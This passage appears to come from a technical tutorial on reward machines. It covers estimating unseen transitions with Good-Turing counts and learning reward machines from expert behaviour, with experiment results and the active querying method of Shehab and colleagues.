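The last step can use a separate default for each event instead of one rule for the whole machine. If the designer declares that decorations are fatal and everything else is harmless, all five open entries in the coffee machine are correct, while the best single default got three. The same kind of advance knowledge about errors shortens the tests of L#. However, a default per event fails if the event's effect depends on the machine state, for example if the mail room spills coffee only when the agent is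 carrying some. Whoever answers a question about an open entry should therefore know which machine state it concerns.

### How often the agent will meet a gap

If the remaining gaps are too numerous to settle, it helps to know how often the agent will encounter one. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the pairs that occurred exactly once:

probability that the next pair is new ≈ (number of pairs seen exactly once) / (number of steps).

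If 12 pairs occurred once in 1,000 steps, the estimate is 1.2%. This works because if we set aside one of the 1,000 steps at random, its pair would have been new after the other 999 only if it occurred once. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 steps.

At 1.2% per step, the chance of meeting at least one unseen pair is about 13% on a 12-step delivery and 70% over 100 steps. These figures assume that steps are independent, but steps in the same episode are not, so counting by episode is more reliable. If nine pairs each appeared in exactly one of 100 episodes, the next episode should contain about 0.09 unseen pairs on average.

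The two coffee traces are far too short for a serious estimate, but they show how the counting works. Their eight steps cover five different pairs. Three of these pairs occur only once (coffee in u0, and the empty label and the office in u1), so the estimate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

The estimate covers all unseen pairs together, so it doesn't identify which pair will come up or whether that pair will matter. More importantly, it assumes that future steps come from the same source as the recorded ones, and training breaks this assumption. Suppose the 1.2% comes from an exploring agent that never crossed a decoration with coffee. An agent trained on the self-loop machine takes the short route across a decoration on every delivery. If it needs eight steps to fetch the coffee and four to reach the office, one step in 12 uses (u1, d). This is 8.3% of steps, about seven times the estimate for all unseen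 pairs.

New traces from the trained agent don't give a general answer either. After a thousand identical deliveries, every pair on the route has occurred at least a thousand times, so the estimate is 0. This is correct for that policy in that office, but it no longer applies once the agent retrains, since the agent could then go somewhere else under a new machine.

### What an expert's behaviour can settle

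Recordings of an expert can close some gaps without an experiment. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* defines two reward machines as policy-equivalent in a given environment if experts trained on them would act identically after every possible history. Observing an expert cannot distinguish between such machines, so a learner can at best identify the group of policy-equivalent machines that contains the true one.

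The definition requires more than having the same best route. The expert in this setting maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so its action probabilities also depend on the value of its second choice. If (u1, d) changed from a sink to a reset, the clean route would still be best, but the expert would take the short route somewhat more often.

The experiments in the paper count how many machines remain. A solver lists every solution that fits the evidence, and solutions that differ only in the names of their states count as one machine:

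| Task | Evidence | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | Expert's policy after histories of up to 6 labels | 1 |
| The same, with a hallway between the rooms | Up to 9 labels | 1 |
| Stack blocks while avoiding a bad arrangement, at most 3 machine states | Up to 8 labels | 1, smaller than the true machine |
| The same, at most 4 machine states | Up to 8 labels | Over 1,000 solutions, including renamings |
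| Touch three targets in order with a robot arm | 1 million trajectories | 2 |
| Real mice in a maze, at most 2 machine states | 200 trajectories of 22 steps | 1 |

The patrol result is encouraging because the general guarantee would have required histories of 256 labels. The hallway made the task harder without changing the machine, because the expert had to cross unmarked floor between rooms and so needed longer histories to reach the same states.

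In the stacking task, the expert behaves the same way after reaching a dead end as after succeeding. In the true machine, success leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, while the bad arrangement gives 0.2 once and then 0 forever. Nothing the expert does in either final state changes its reward, so it acts at random in both, and the solver can merge them. According to the paper, a unique machine of the true size would require longer histories. But longer histories alone can't separate the two final states, because the expert behaves identically in both at every depth. Likewise, in the coffee task, an expert that has broken a decoration would act just like one that has made its delivery. The evidence that decorations are bad has to come from the route the expert chose beforehand.

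In the robot-arm experiment, the learner had to estimate the expert's action probabilities from recorded trajectories. Some pairs of histories seemed to show different behaviour by chance. These false alarms made up between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs, enough that no machine satisfied every pair. The learner therefore searched for machines that satisfied as many pairs as possible, and two remained. The same two remained when the researchers used the true machine to remove the false alarms, so the ambiguity came from evidence missing from the million trajectories rather than from statistical noise.

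The mouse result is unique only if the machine is limited to two states. In it, thirsty mice head for water first and then explore or go home, which matches earlier observations of these animals.

#### Choosing what to ask the expert

Shehab and colleagues go further by choosing which histories to query. Their learner starts with a set of machines that fit short histories. It then looks for two longer histories that end at the same place in the environment and that about half the machines send to the same state. If the expert acts differently after the two, the learner discards those machines.

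They tested this on a grid of 16 cells. In a task of carrying goods between two points while avoiding a danger zone, more than 150,000 solutions fit histories of length 3, and the learner kept 10,000 of them. When it compared 100 candidates at a time, all 15 trials reached the true machine by length 12. Randomly chosen questions had eliminated almost none of the candidates by length 20.

In the patrol task, the learner began with 1,152 solutions, and 36 would remain if only the names were undetermined. When it chose questions from 200 candidates at a time, 96.6% of 30 trials reached 36 solutions by length 13, while random questions still left 378 on average. Choosing questions also saved memory, producing 292,000 pairs with different behaviour at length 13, compared with 414 million from using every history up to length 9.

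These questions are chosen to eliminate machines, whether or not those machines would make the agent behave differently on its route. For the 108 completions of the coffee machine, the rule would rate some questions about mail, a second cup and decorations as equally useful. For example, comparing the histories (c) and (c, m) separates the 36 machines that stay in u1 on mail from the 72 that don't, and comparing (c) and (c, d) gives the same split for decorations. In the floor plan above, only the answer about decorations affects the delivery.

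Shehab and colleagues suggest that a learner could stop earlier, once all remaining machines are policy-equivalent. That would avoid questions about pairs that can't occur, but the question about mail would remain, because an expert in the mail room with coffee walks to the office if the machine stays in u1 and back to the coffee machine if it resets. The answer doesn't matter for an agent that never enters the mail room.
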